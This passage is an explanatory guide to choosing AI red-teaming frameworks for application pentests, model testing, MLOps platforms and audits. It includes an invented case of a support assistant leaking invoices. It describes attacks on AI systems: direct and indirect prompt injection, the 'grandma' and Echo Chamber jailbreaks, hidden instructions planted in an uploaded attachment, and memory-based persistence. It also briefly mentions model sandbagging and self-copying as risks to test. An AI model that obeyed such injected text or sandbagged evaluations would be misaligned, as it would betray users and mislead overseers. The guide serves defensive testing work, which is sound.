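# Choosing an AI red-teaming framework for applications, models, MLOps platforms and compliance audits

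## Four kinds of engagement and six frameworks

AI red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find ways an AI system fails. The name comes from the military. In Kriegsspiel, a war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there through Cold War simulations to the US National Security Agency, whose red teams began assessing the security of classified systems in the 1980s. AI developers adopted the practice much later. OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest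 AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

Many firms now sell AI red teaming, but a buyer can't learn much about the work from the name alone. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, defined it as an effort to find "flaws and vulnerabilities", including discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and potential misuse. That definition covers almost any problem with an AI system. Majumdar and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on the scope of the practice or on how to assess it, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, says that it "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". Practitioners also disagree. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), one described red teaming as simulating hackers to find flaws in networks and systems, while a risk management expert compared it to content moderation. A company may need either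 kind of work, but if it hires a specialist in the other, even a competent report won't cover the risks it wanted tested.

At least four kinds of engagement are called AI red teaming. They differ in target, client and the question the client wants answered, and telling them apart requires a few terms.

### Models, applications and agents

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. An application is the software through which people use a model. A shop's customer-service chat, for example, includes a login page, an order database and the instructions that the developer places before every conversation. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools. The shop's assistant is an agent if it can issue refunds without a clerk.

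Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, describe most AI systems as one or more models inside many layers of traditional software. Attackers look for the weakest point in any layer. Secure components can be insecure in combination, but a system can also be secure with an insecure model inside it if the controls around the model work.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an office assistant that can read and send email and has access to private company data. An attacker emails the company a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and sends the data out. This is indirect prompt injection, because the text arrives in material the assistant reads. A user who types "ignore your instructions" into the chat window is attempting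 direct prompt injection.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its provider trained it to refuse. *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* (Cheah, 2026) describes the "grandma" attack, in which the attacker uses a grandmother persona to coax a chatbot into giving harmful answers or writing malicious code. Cheah classifies this as prompt injection, and people often use the two terms loosely, but the distinction is useful for testing. The office assistant that leaks a mailbox may do nothing its provider trained it to refuse, since sending email is its ordinary work. An application can therefore leak data even if its model resists jailbreaks very well, and a vendor who tests it only with jailbreak prompts will miss the leak.

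### The four engagements

An application penetration test, or pentest, checks whether an attacker can make a working application reveal data or take actions that it should not. The client is the company that built or runs the application. In *How to Choose the Right AI Testing Approach*, a guide from the security firm HackerOne, Bozdemir suggests adding a few AI checks to an existing pentest when the AI is a minor feature that uses a commercial model and has no tools or long-term memory. Once the AI touches sensitive data or internal systems, Bozdemir recommends a standalone AI pentest together with red teaming. HackerOne sells all of these services, so it benefits from advising clients to buy more as their systems grow, but the dividing line is sensible. Typical checks cover prompt injection, whether model output is cleaned before other software uses it, and the permissions on each tool.

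Before release, a model provider tests the model itself. The provider is the client, and it often recruits outsiders to do the probing. It wants to know what harm the model could do or assist once large numbers of strangers can use it, and whether the safeguards hold. This takes subject expertise as well as skill at breaking software. Sinha and colleagues advise teams to consult chemists or virologists on AI-assisted weapons, and psychologists or sociologists on psychosocial harms. Testing before release matters most for a provider that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, because it cannot fix a weakness in copies that other people already hold.

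A test of an MLOps platform targets the shared systems on which an organisation trains, stores, deploys and monitors its models. The client is whoever runs the platform. Testers check whether an intruder, or an employee with too many permissions, could tamper with training data, copy a model or swap it for another, and whether anyone would notice. Sinha and colleagues list the assets at risk, including training datasets, model architectures and weights, and the training and inference pipelines that an attacker might disrupt. Most of the work involves accounts, permissions, storage and logs, and testers may not need to write any prompts, so a vendor who offers a library of jailbreaks for a platform test has misunderstood the request.

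A compliance audit examines how an organisation governs its AI, specifically whether it manages AI risk in the way that a law, a standard or its own policy requires. The client may be a board, a regulator, a large customer, or the organisation itself preparing for someone else's audit. An auditor can do this work without attacking any system. Vendors also sell test results as compliance evidence. Bozdemir's top tier of service, for example, includes quarterly "defensibility packets" that map test results to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, an ISO standard and the EU AI Act. Such a packet is good evidence that testing took place, but weak evidence of who accepted the remaining risk, on what authority, and whether anyone fixed the findings, all of which an auditor will want to see.

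### Pentest, red-team exercise or audit

Cybersecurity has long distinguished between pentests, red-team exercises and audits. In a pentest, testers try to demonstrate as many exploitable weaknesses as they can in a defined system within a limited time. In a red-team exercise, they pursue an objective, such as reaching the payroll database, the way a particular adversary would, and also test whether the defenders detect them and respond. In an audit, an auditor compares evidence with a list of requirements and reports where the two do not match.

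Sellers of AI testing distinguish pentesting from red teaming differently. Bozdemir defines an AI pentest as structured work from a checklist, and AI red teaming as the creative search for misuse that a script would not catch. This definition no longer considers whether the defenders noticed. Sinha and colleagues draw on an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams to show how much the two communities differ. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported the preparatory stages that cyber teams treat as routine, such as agreeing on the engagement beforehand and scanning the target. A buyer would benefit from asking whether a vendor's staff come from AI or cyber red teaming.

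Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to merge into cybersecurity as a specialism. Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that adopting the habits of cybersecurity would give a young field the wrong structure. The case for merging looks strong for applications and platforms, because so much of the target is ordinary software, but weaker for testing a model before release. In another of CSET's examples, a chatbot gives false legal advice to a user who then acts on it in court. Imitating intruders is little help with this problem, because nobody broke in.

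A clean result from any engagement is only as good as the threat model, the statement of who might attack, what they want, and what they know and can do. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope, but if it fears someone who could persuade a clerk to open the door, it gives them personnel files. A vault that withstands the lockpicks might still be opened by a clerk. With AI, a pass is also never final. Cheah contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack that smuggles database commands into a web form and has a standard fix. Prompt injection exploits what language models are designed to do, which is act on natural language, so Cheah doubts that anyone can fully prevent it and thinks testers can offer only statistical assurance.

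The contract should also fix how much access the testers get:

- **Black-box:** The testers have what an outsider has, usually a public address or an ordinary account. They learn about the system by sending inputs and reading outputs.
- **Grey-box:** The client adds some inside knowledge, for example an account in each user role, the developer's standing instructions to the model and a diagram of the architecture.
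- **White-box:** The client opens everything, including source code, configuration and, for a model, the weights. With the weights, testers can calculate which changes to an input will push the output where they want it, where black-box testers have to search by trial and error.

These terms come from ordinary software and fit AI imperfectly. A company that builds on a commercial model can show testers all of its own code but doesn't have the model's weights, so the model remains a black box even in a "white-box" test. Sinha and colleagues note that people call AI models black boxes because it is hard to work out from the internal mechanism why a given failure occurred. This is true even for a tester who has all the weights. Grey-box access is probably the best value for most application pentests, since real attackers can spend months on reconnaissance and a client pays for testers by the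 day. A provider that plans to publish its weights should pay for white-box testing, because every attacker will have that access from the day of release.

### Six documents of different kinds

Six frameworks often appear in proposals for this work. They are different kinds of documents, though people compare them as if they were rival products.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose volunteers write free guidance for people who build and test software. For AI, it publishes ranked lists of risks and guides to testing for them. The best-known list is the Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications.

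MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Security analysts and red teams are its main readers. In its survey of these frameworks, the software company Red Hat recommends ATLAS for anticipating what attackers might do and for adding AI threats to existing penetration tests.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two of the six. Its adversarial machine learning taxonomy classifies attacks and mitigations and includes a glossary, for people who design, evaluate or govern AI systems and need a shared vocabulary. Its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary management process with four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. It is best suited to executives, risk officers and auditors.

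OpenAI's paper on external red teaming describes how the company chooses outside experts, what access they get and what happens to their results. Its obvious audience is other model providers, who are not required to follow the same practices.

The Databricks AI Security Framework (DASF) is a control catalogue for security and data teams that run a data and AI platform, the kind of product Databricks sells. It lists the risks for each component of such a platform and the controls that reduce them.

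OWASP's guides contain procedures that a tester can follow, and another company could adapt OpenAI's way of working. The other four frameworks, ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy, the AI RMF and DASF, contain no test procedure, so a proposal to "test against MITRE ATLAS" leaves open what the testers will do. Cheah similarly argues that taxonomies are insufficient on their own, and Red Hat concludes that no single framework covers all of AI security and safety. A buyer therefore has to decide what evidence is needed before choosing a framework.

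### "Super intelligence" in NIST's titles

Anyone who looks up the NIST documents will now meet the unfamiliar term "Super Intelligence", or "SI". On 29 September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that directs executive agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" on their websites and in their reports, correspondence and other non-statutory documents (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds, but the order uses the US Code's existing definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A bank's credit-scoring model therefore counts as super intelligence on a federal website. Dickey, in *AI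 by any other name?*, expects terminology problems in governance programmes but finds the legal definitions unchanged for now.

Both NIST frameworks are changing names in the process. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), the new draft of the taxonomy, builds on a series that NIST numbered AI 100-2, but it is numbered SP 2400-102 and covers the security of "SI systems". In a bulletin of 9 November, NIST (2026) described the draft's focus as attacks on "Agentic SI Systems", meaning agents in the ordinary sense, and invited comments until 18 December. A month later, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to the AI RMF 1.0. Other titles also use "SI", such as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

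The old names are still in use. NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), has a new title but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework", and Giella found the old and new terms side by side on the sites of several federal departments. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Auditors should search a company's files for both terms.

### The short answer

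The leading framework in the table below best fits the evidence the client needs. The supporting framework supplies something the leading one lacks, such as standard names for attacks or test results for an auditor to examine.

| Engagement | Question | Evidence needed | Leading framework | Supporting framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application pentest | Can an attacker make this application leak data or take actions it should not? | Exploits that the client can reproduce | OWASP's guides | MITRE ATLAS |
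| Model testing before release | What harm could this model do or assist, and do its safeguards hold? | Findings from expert probing, then controlled measurements | OpenAI's account of its red teaming | NIST adversarial machine learning taxonomy |
| MLOps platform test | Can someone steal or tamper with data and models, and would anyone notice? | Inspected configurations, permissions and logs, with tests of key controls | Databricks DASF | MITRE ATLAS |
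| Compliance audit | Does the organisation manage AI risk as its obligations require? | Policies, risk decisions, test reports and records of fixes | NIST AI RMF | OWASP's guides for applications, DASF for platforms |

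## Demonstrated exploits in application tests with OWASP

The client for an application pentest needs exploits, meaning successful attacks documented so that its engineers can repeat them. Engineers who can't reproduce a failure will struggle to find its cause and can't tell whether a fix has worked. The exploit also has to affect the client's data or systems. The testing firm Schellman, in *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), suggests that clients identify the worst outcome for their application and work with the testers to simulate it. Schellman wants testers to show the full impact of a weakness, within the agreed scope, as well as identify it.

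A rude or odd reply seldom meets this standard. If a tester coaxes a shop's chatbot into swearing, the result is embarrassing, but nobody has lost data or money. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* tells testers to judge harmful content by its audience, what users know about the system, and how easily they could find the same thing elsewhere. A napalm recipe that anyone can look up adds little risk. But a car dealer's chatbot that quotes an absurdly low price could be a serious finding if a court would hold the dealer to it, and swearing matters a good deal in a homework helper for eight-year-olds.

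Testers also tend to report leaked system prompts, the developer's standing instructions to the model. OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers can discover these instructions and to keep no secrets in them. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Invicti, OWASP's severity scale for such leaks runs from informational to critical. A leak belongs at the bottom of that scale if the instructions only set a friendly tone, and near the top if they contain a password that the tester uses to log in.

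A model asked for another customer's address may invent one, and the reply will look exactly like a data leak. The tester has to compare it with the real record before calling it a finding. On its page *AI Red Teaming*, OWASP suggests asking how far an injection got and what it enabled. For a pentest, what it enabled matters most.

### Risk lists, test methods and buying criteria

OWASP publishes many documents about AI, so a proposal "based on OWASP" could mean many different things. Some of the documents list risks, others describe how to test for them, and one helps buyers choose a tester.

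OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its best-known risk list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, on 3 August, so proposals that cite the 2025 edition are out of date. Most of the entries moved:

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Private data reaches replies, logs or tool calls |
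| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A downloaded model or add-on is compromised |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone tampers with data used in training, tuning or retrieval |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | An attacker runs up costs or slows the service |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A person or program acts on false output |
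| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as "system prompt leakage" | Users extract instructions or tool descriptions |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Document search returns material it should not |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software uses model output without checking it |

Respan (2026), a vendor of red-teaming software, points out that the reshuffle changed the meaning of LLM06 from excessive agency in the 2025 edition to unbounded consumption in the current one. Each finding should therefore be labeled with the edition's year as well as the code.

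OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, is separate from its LLM list. *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026) assigns the LLM list to the model layer and the agentic list to the execution layer. The LLM list applies when the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list also applies once the model acts through tools and carries memory between sessions. Many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two layers, and OWASP advises reading both lists. A support assistant that can issue refunds needs both, while one that only answers questions probably needs only the LLM list.

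OWASP offers test methods in the GenAI Red Teaming Guide, the GenAI Red Teaming Manual and the AI Testing Guide. The AI Testing Guide has the widest scope. Respan says it covers reliability, fairness, privacy and compliance as well as resistance to attack, which suits a client who wants to know whether a system is trustworthy overall. The AI Exchange's testing chapter is more useful for a pentest because it gives step-by-step procedures for prompt injection and for applications that search documents.

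A buyer can consult the Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling before signing a contract. OWASP's *Red Teaming & Evaluation* page describes it as a practical guide for organisations assessing red-teaming services or automated tools.

### From the 2025 Guide to the 2026 Manual

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides red teaming into four areas. Model evaluation tests for weaknesses in the model itself, such as toxic or biased output. Implementation testing covers the prompts, filters and guardrails that developers put around it. System testing covers the whole application environment, including storage and connections to other software. Runtime testing examines how users or outside agents might manipulate the model during real use.

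These areas help a team decide where to look, but they give it less help with what to do on Monday morning. OWASP itself called the Guide a "high-level, introductory primer" and promised later papers with practical procedures. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, follows an engagement from start to finish in eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the Manual, described each phase when the draft went out for public comment in July:

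1. Planning and scoping. The team sets its objectives, finds people with the right mix of skills and agrees on rules of engagement.
2. Reconnaissance. Testers study the target's design, behaviour and defences. They might infer which family of models it uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests.
3. Surface mapping. Testers chart every point where someone could reach or influence the system. They mark the data flows, the guardrails and the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust. Laying known threats over this map produces a test plan.
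4. Exploitation. Testers carry out the attacks, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned documents, model extraction and instructions hidden in images or audio.
5. Persistence and escalation. Testers check whether a compromise outlasts one chat, for example by corrupting an agent's memory, and whether they can push the system into restricted actions.
6. Impact assessment. The team works out what data the attack exposed and how far the damage could spread, and then rates the severity on a consistent scale.
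7. Evaluation and reporting. The team scores the results in a way that others can reproduce and writes them up for executives, engineers and compliance staff. The metrics include attack success rate and pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.
8. Remediation. For each confirmed exploit, the testers give the defenders a way to detect it. The attack also joins the automated tests that run when developers change the software.

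The Guide's quick-start steps already cover scoping, threat modelling, reporting and retesting after fixes. The Manual adds an order for the work, a separate phase for persistence and a requirement to supply a detection method with every exploit. Persistence should have its own phase because testers who start a new chat for every prompt can't see an attack that stays inactive in a document until it takes effect in someone else's session. Remediation is the phase most likely to be dropped from a fixed-price pentest, since many contracts end when the report arrives. A buyer who wants it should write it into the contract.

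### A support assistant that leaks invoices

The company and results in this example are invented. A broadband company runs a support assistant for logged-in customers. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before the model answers, a search program called the retriever finds relevant passages in the company's documents and adds them to the prompt. These documents are help articles, past support tickets and the invoices that staff attached to those tickets.

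Each passage from a customer's file should carry that customer's number, so that the retriever can withhold it from everyone else. Because of a bug, the program that loads the documents copies the number onto each ticket but not onto the attachments. The retriever treats a passage without a number as a help article, which any customer may read.

#### Scope and set-up

The company's worst case is one customer reading another's records, so the testers make that their objective. They get grey-box access, with two test accounts, the system prompt, an architecture diagram and a way to query the retriever directly. They work on a copy of the live system and follow the AI Exchange's procedure by keeping the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration, with all filters switched on.

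The test accounts belong to two fictitious customers, Ana and Ben. Ben's file includes a ticket with an attached invoice, which carries the reference KESTREL-4471. That reference appears nowhere else in the system, so if Ana sees it, the assistant can't have made it up. The contract forbids the testers from looking for real customers' data and requires them to stop and call the company if any appears. The contract doesn't cover the telephone version of the assistant.

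Schellman reminds clients that ordinary web vulnerabilities remain "very much in play" when a company adds AI to an application, so the testers also check the login page, the upload form and the rest of the website in the usual way.

#### Test cases and repeated trials

The testers first log in as Ben and ask for Ben's own invoice, to confirm that the assistant works normally. They then try to reach the invoice in five ways that should fail. They load the invoice through the company's real loading program, because pasting it into the prompt would bypass the step that contains the bug.

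| Test | What the testers do | Leaks before the fix | Leaks after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever search | As Ana, search for Ben's invoice without involving the model | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ordinary question | As Ana, ask why this month's bill went up | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Direct request | As Ana, ask for Ben's latest invoice by name | 18 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gradual request | As Ana, steer a ten-message chat from billing in general to Ben's invoice | 31 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
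| Planted instructions | As Ana, upload an attachment with hidden text that tells the assistant to put invoice details into a web link; then ask about billing as Ben | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

A script sends the prompts and searches each reply for KESTREL-4471, so nobody has to read hundreds of transcripts. In the test with planted instructions, it looks for KESTREL-4471 inside a link to the testers' own server. The testers also vary the wording and format of their prompts, in case a filter blocks only one version. According to the AI Exchange, a filter that stops most variants offers limited reassurance, because attackers have tools that generate more.

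The repetition is necessary because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The direct request failed in 32 of 50 attempts, so a tester who tried it once would probably have reported a pass. An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds 36% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

$$1 - 0.64^5 \approx 0.89$$

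This is pass@k with *k* = 5. The AI Exchange asks testers to report such rates instead of a single pass or fail, though measuring them properly takes more care than is usually possible in a pentest.

The retriever search gives the same result every time because it is ordinary software. Under the AI Exchange's rule, retrieving an unauthorised passage counts as a failure even if the model does not use it, since "the data has already left the trust boundary". The chat tests are still worth running because they can show Ana reading Ben's invoice. A manager may put off the repair if told only that the retriever returned an unfiltered passage.

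The gradual request worked better than the direct one. This fits the AI Exchange's guidance, which tells testers to test single messages and long conversations separately because safeguards that hold in the first message may fail by the tenth.

#### Proof

For each test that leaked, the report gives the exact messages, the account, the time, the model version and the number of attempts. It also includes the retriever's log, which shows that Ben's passage entered a prompt in Ana's session, and a copy of the planted invoice for comparison. The company's engineers can use these to repeat the attack without the testers' help.

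The testers still have to show how far the problem extends. They create ten more fictitious customers with marked invoices, search for the invoices as Ana and retrieve all ten. This is good evidence that the bug affects attachments generally, and the testers obtained it without opening any real customer's file.

#### Severity

The AI Exchange ranks findings in a RAG application by whether the weakness crosses a trust boundary, how much of the document collection it affects and whether the output can trigger further actions. For agents, it adds how much the system does on its own and whether the effect persists between sessions, can spread to other agents and can be undone.

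The testers rate this finding critical, the highest level on the company's four-step scale, because any customer can read other customers' invoices from an ordinary account, every attachment is exposed, and the disclosure can't be undone. The assistant has no tools, so the attacker can't change an account or move money. Another tester might rate the finding "high" for that reason, so the report should include the reasons for the rating so that the client can disagree with it.

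The single leak from Ana's ordinary question may be the most worrying result in the table. One leak in 50 gives only a very rough estimate of the rate, but if the company handles 3,000 billing chats a day, a 2% rate would mean about 60 disclosures a day with no attacker involved. The AI Exchange warns against dismissing rare outcomes when their impact is high.

Some clients will want a numerical score. OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 by March 2026, according to the unsigned wiki entry *OWASP*. The system extends CVSS 4.0, the usual scoring system for software vulnerabilities. At this early version, its scores are better used to supplement a written justification than to replace it.

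#### Fix and retest

The quickest fix would be to add a line to the system prompt telling the assistant never to discuss other customers. The direct request would then probably succeed less often, but the retriever would still pass Ben's invoice to the model in Ana's session. The AI Exchange warns that an injection can override any control that exists only in the system prompt.

The company instead corrects the loading program so that attachments carry the customer number, and it rebuilds the index. It also changes the retriever to withhold any passage without a number unless an employee has marked it as public. The retriever takes the customer's number from the login session, which chat input cannot alter. Dave Hayes of the software firm FusionAuth described the benefit of this sort of design to the security vendor ReversingLabs, saying that a breach becomes a log entry if a fooled agent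 can reach only one record.

The testers then repeat all five tests with the same number of attempts. They check that Ben can still see his own invoice, since a retriever that returned nothing to anyone would also score zero leaks. They upload an attachment after removing its number, and they delete an invoice to check that it disappears from the index and any cached copies.

The zero for the retriever search is the strongest result of the retest, because the access check now runs in ordinary code that engineers can read. The zeros for the chat tests are weaker evidence alone, because 50 failed attempts don't guarantee that the next one will fail. Together, the results are convincing evidence that the company has closed this leak.

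In line with the Manual's last phase, the testers also leave an alert in place that fires if one customer's passage enters another customer's session, and the company adds the five tests to its release process. If the company later lets the assistant issue refunds, it will need further controls. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026) covers identity, access and runtime protection for that kind of system.

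#### Report

The report lists the leak under LLM02:2026 (sensitive information disclosure) and LLM09:2026 (vector and embedding weaknesses), and the planted instructions under LLM01:2026 (prompt injection). It can also include MITRE ATLAS technique numbers for the company's security analysts. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) matches OWASP's risks to entries in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS.

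The report also lists what the testers didn't examine, starting with the telephone version of the assistant. The AI Exchange treats an untested route into the system as a finding. Without that list, a reader could assume that a report on the website's assistant also clears the telephone version, which may use the same retriever.

### Published results

OWASP provides little evidence of how often tests like this find serious flaws in real applications. Its largest body of evidence concerns incidents. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders collected 7,714 records for the 2026 list from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. They built classifiers to read the records, and 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort.

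This record counts for a quarter of the final ranking, and a vote by practitioners counts for the rest. The project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of people. Even so, Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years the project had enough data to influence the decision.

Sensitive information disclosure ranked similarly in the vote and the incident record, and both support the rise of excessive agency. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

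That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the voters had overestimated the risk. Some injections may also be missing from the count because the incidents were recorded as the data leaks they caused. The incident data can't show which explanation is correct, and since testing for prompt injection takes little effort, the low count isn't a good reason to drop it.

Incident counts also have no denominator, because they leave out applications that ran without trouble and those with unreported flaws. Estimating how often pentests succeed would require a known number of applications, a stated method and a count of the clean results. Testing firms hold reports that could supply this information, but confidentiality agreements keep most of these reports private, and the firms have a commercial interest in publicising the alarming ones.

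NeuralTrust, a vendor, says that the Manual's appendix features its Echo Chamber jailbreak and documents the technique's use against frontier models. The attacker repeatedly gets a model to refer back to its own earlier replies until its safety filters erode. This claim is about models and doesn't show how many applications would reveal a customer's records. Another vendor, Respan, grades a client's agent with a letter and a "resistance rate", but cautions that the rate summarises one run, against one scope, with one budget.

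### The checklist objection

A ranked list of ten risks can lead people to test ten things and stop. OWASP offers its lists as guidance and can't enforce them, but Respan observes that auditors and large customers treat them as a baseline. A vendor can satisfy them by sending one stock prompt for each entry and reporting ten passes, even though the application may still be vulnerable. At the broadband company, a single direct request would have missed the leak about two times in three. A team that worked down the list in order and ran short of time might never have tested the retriever, because document search comes ninth. The ranking reflects risk across the whole field, so it can't show which risk is worst in a given application.

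OWASP's answer is, in part, that the list was never meant to be used alone. The AI Exchange tells testers to adapt their attacks to the application, define minimum coverage in advance and report whatever they left out. OWASP (2026) also stresses that it checked its experts' opinions against real incidents for the 2026 edition. The list's leaders, quoted by Invicti, give advice that underlies all ten entries: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They want developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone does fool the model. A company that takes this advice will spend more effort on permissions than on passing tests.

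This is a good answer for testers who read the methods as well as the list, but it is less useful to a buyer whose contract specifies only "OWASP Top 10". Respan is a vendor, but its scoping advice would fix most such contracts. For each entry, the parties name the feature that makes the risk possible and the access needed to test it. Testing for supply chain and poisoning risks, for example, requires seeing how the company obtains its models and data. A tester with only a chat window can't do that, so the report should mark both entries as untested.

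Larry Maccherone, founder of the firm Lumenize, accepts OWASP's advice in principle but has a deeper objection. Maccherone told ReversingLabs that the industry will hear "contain the damage" and add more approval steps. Reviewers can inspect ordinary software before release because it stays the same, but an agent's behaviour is new on every run, so Maccherone would rather invest in noticing failures quickly and learning from them. The argument has little force against the broadband company's fix, which is an ordinary access check, but is much stronger for an agent that chooses its own steps, because a two-week pentest covers only a small sample of its possible behaviour. In OWASP's method, the alerts and repeat tests in the Manual's last phase come closest to the feedback Maccherone wants.

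## Expert probing in model testing with OpenAI's method

The broadband company's testers could recognize a leak because they had planted the invoice themselves, but a model provider preparing a release has no planted invoice to search for. Other companies will build tutoring services, coding agents and medical helplines on the model, and most of those applications don't exist yet, so the provider has to study the model itself. It needs to know which harmful abilities the model has, such as helping an amateur work with a dangerous virus, and how well safeguards such as refusals and filters keep people from using those abilities.

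Testers who held spoken conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o found that it sometimes replied imitating the user's voice. An application test can easily miss problems like this. A company testing a telephone assistant built on GPT-4o would probably have been looking for leaked customer records, and even if it had noticed the imitation, it couldn't have retrained the model.

The case comes from *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, a November 2024 white paper by Lama Ahmad and three colleagues. Another provider can follow the decisions it describes in the same order.

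### Risks and testers

OpenAI begins what it calls a campaign, a scoped piece of red teaming, by deciding which risks to examine. Its own staff draft the first list because they have seen the early evaluation results and expect the model to have improved in certain areas. They also consider past problems with the content policy and likely uses of the model. Ideally, each area has a hypothesis that answers "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For example, a tester can confirm or refute the hypothesis that an untrained person could get working instructions for a nerve agent, whereas "chemistry" is too vague to test. A specific hypothesis also helps the provider decide whom to hire.

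Ahmad and colleagues suggest 16 areas to test. Several concern deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, attack planning, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Others concern harm from good-faith use, such as when a lawyer relies on an invented citation or a biased model marks down a job applicant. One covers signs that the model is aware of its situation or could copy itself without human help. Outside experts can then refine or expand the list, since they know their fields better than OpenAI's staff do.

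OpenAI chooses testers to suit the areas it wants to test. For GPT-4, it prioritised natural science, cybersecurity, and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, expertise in misleading images and biased depictions was more useful. Scientists tested how well the o1 models could write protocols for biology experiments. OpenAI also considers testers' languages, countries, ages, genders and education. It may recruit individuals, academic groups or specialist firms, and a provider can also open the work to the public by offering prizes.

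Matching experts to risks is worth the effort because a tester from the wrong field can raise false alarms and miss real dangers. A security engineer might flag a reaction that every chemistry student learns, then miss a small correction that would fix a failed synthesis.

Internal testers can make a first pass to show outside testers where to concentrate, and they can work on material that the company can't share for legal or commercial reasons.

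### Versions of the model

Testers get different results from different versions of a model, so the provider has to choose the version based on what it wants to learn. The white paper describes four levels of access. In the table, "post-training" means the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Early abilities, in time to influence post-training | Hard to use, so it may hide abilities; shows nothing about the product's safety; may need extra engineering |
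| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests, and what post-training has added | Less safe or differently safe than the product |
| Before release, with safeguards in the model and around it | Whether some of the surrounding filters work | May lack the systems that detect and ban abusive users |
| After release, as users get it | Whether all the protections work together | Users already have the model |

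Early testing leaves more time to act on a finding, but the finding may be obsolete by release. Early testing can also falsely reassure a provider, because a model often answers plain questions poorly before post-training, and a tester may conclude that it lacks an ability that post-training later brings out.

A "helpful-only" model, which is post-trained to answer any request, including harmful ones, partly solves this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving such a model to a panel of experts before the release of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The experts devised their own biological scenarios, worked through them with the model, and scored how much it would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI calls this "subject-matter expert probing" and reserves "red teaming" for attacks on the safeguards. Many people use "red teaming"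 for both, but a provider should plan them separately, because a biologist cannot assess the knowledge of a model that refuses every dangerous request. The panel's scores are expert judgements, and measuring how much a model actually helps a novice requires a controlled study.

Some outside testers of GPT-5 could also read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This helps them catch sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. For the earlier o3 model, OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints (copies saved during development) and the final launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Testing both is worth the extra effort because finding a problem in an early checkpoint leaves time to fix it, and testing the launch candidate shows whether the fix still works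 after the rest of training.

### Instructions, interfaces and reports

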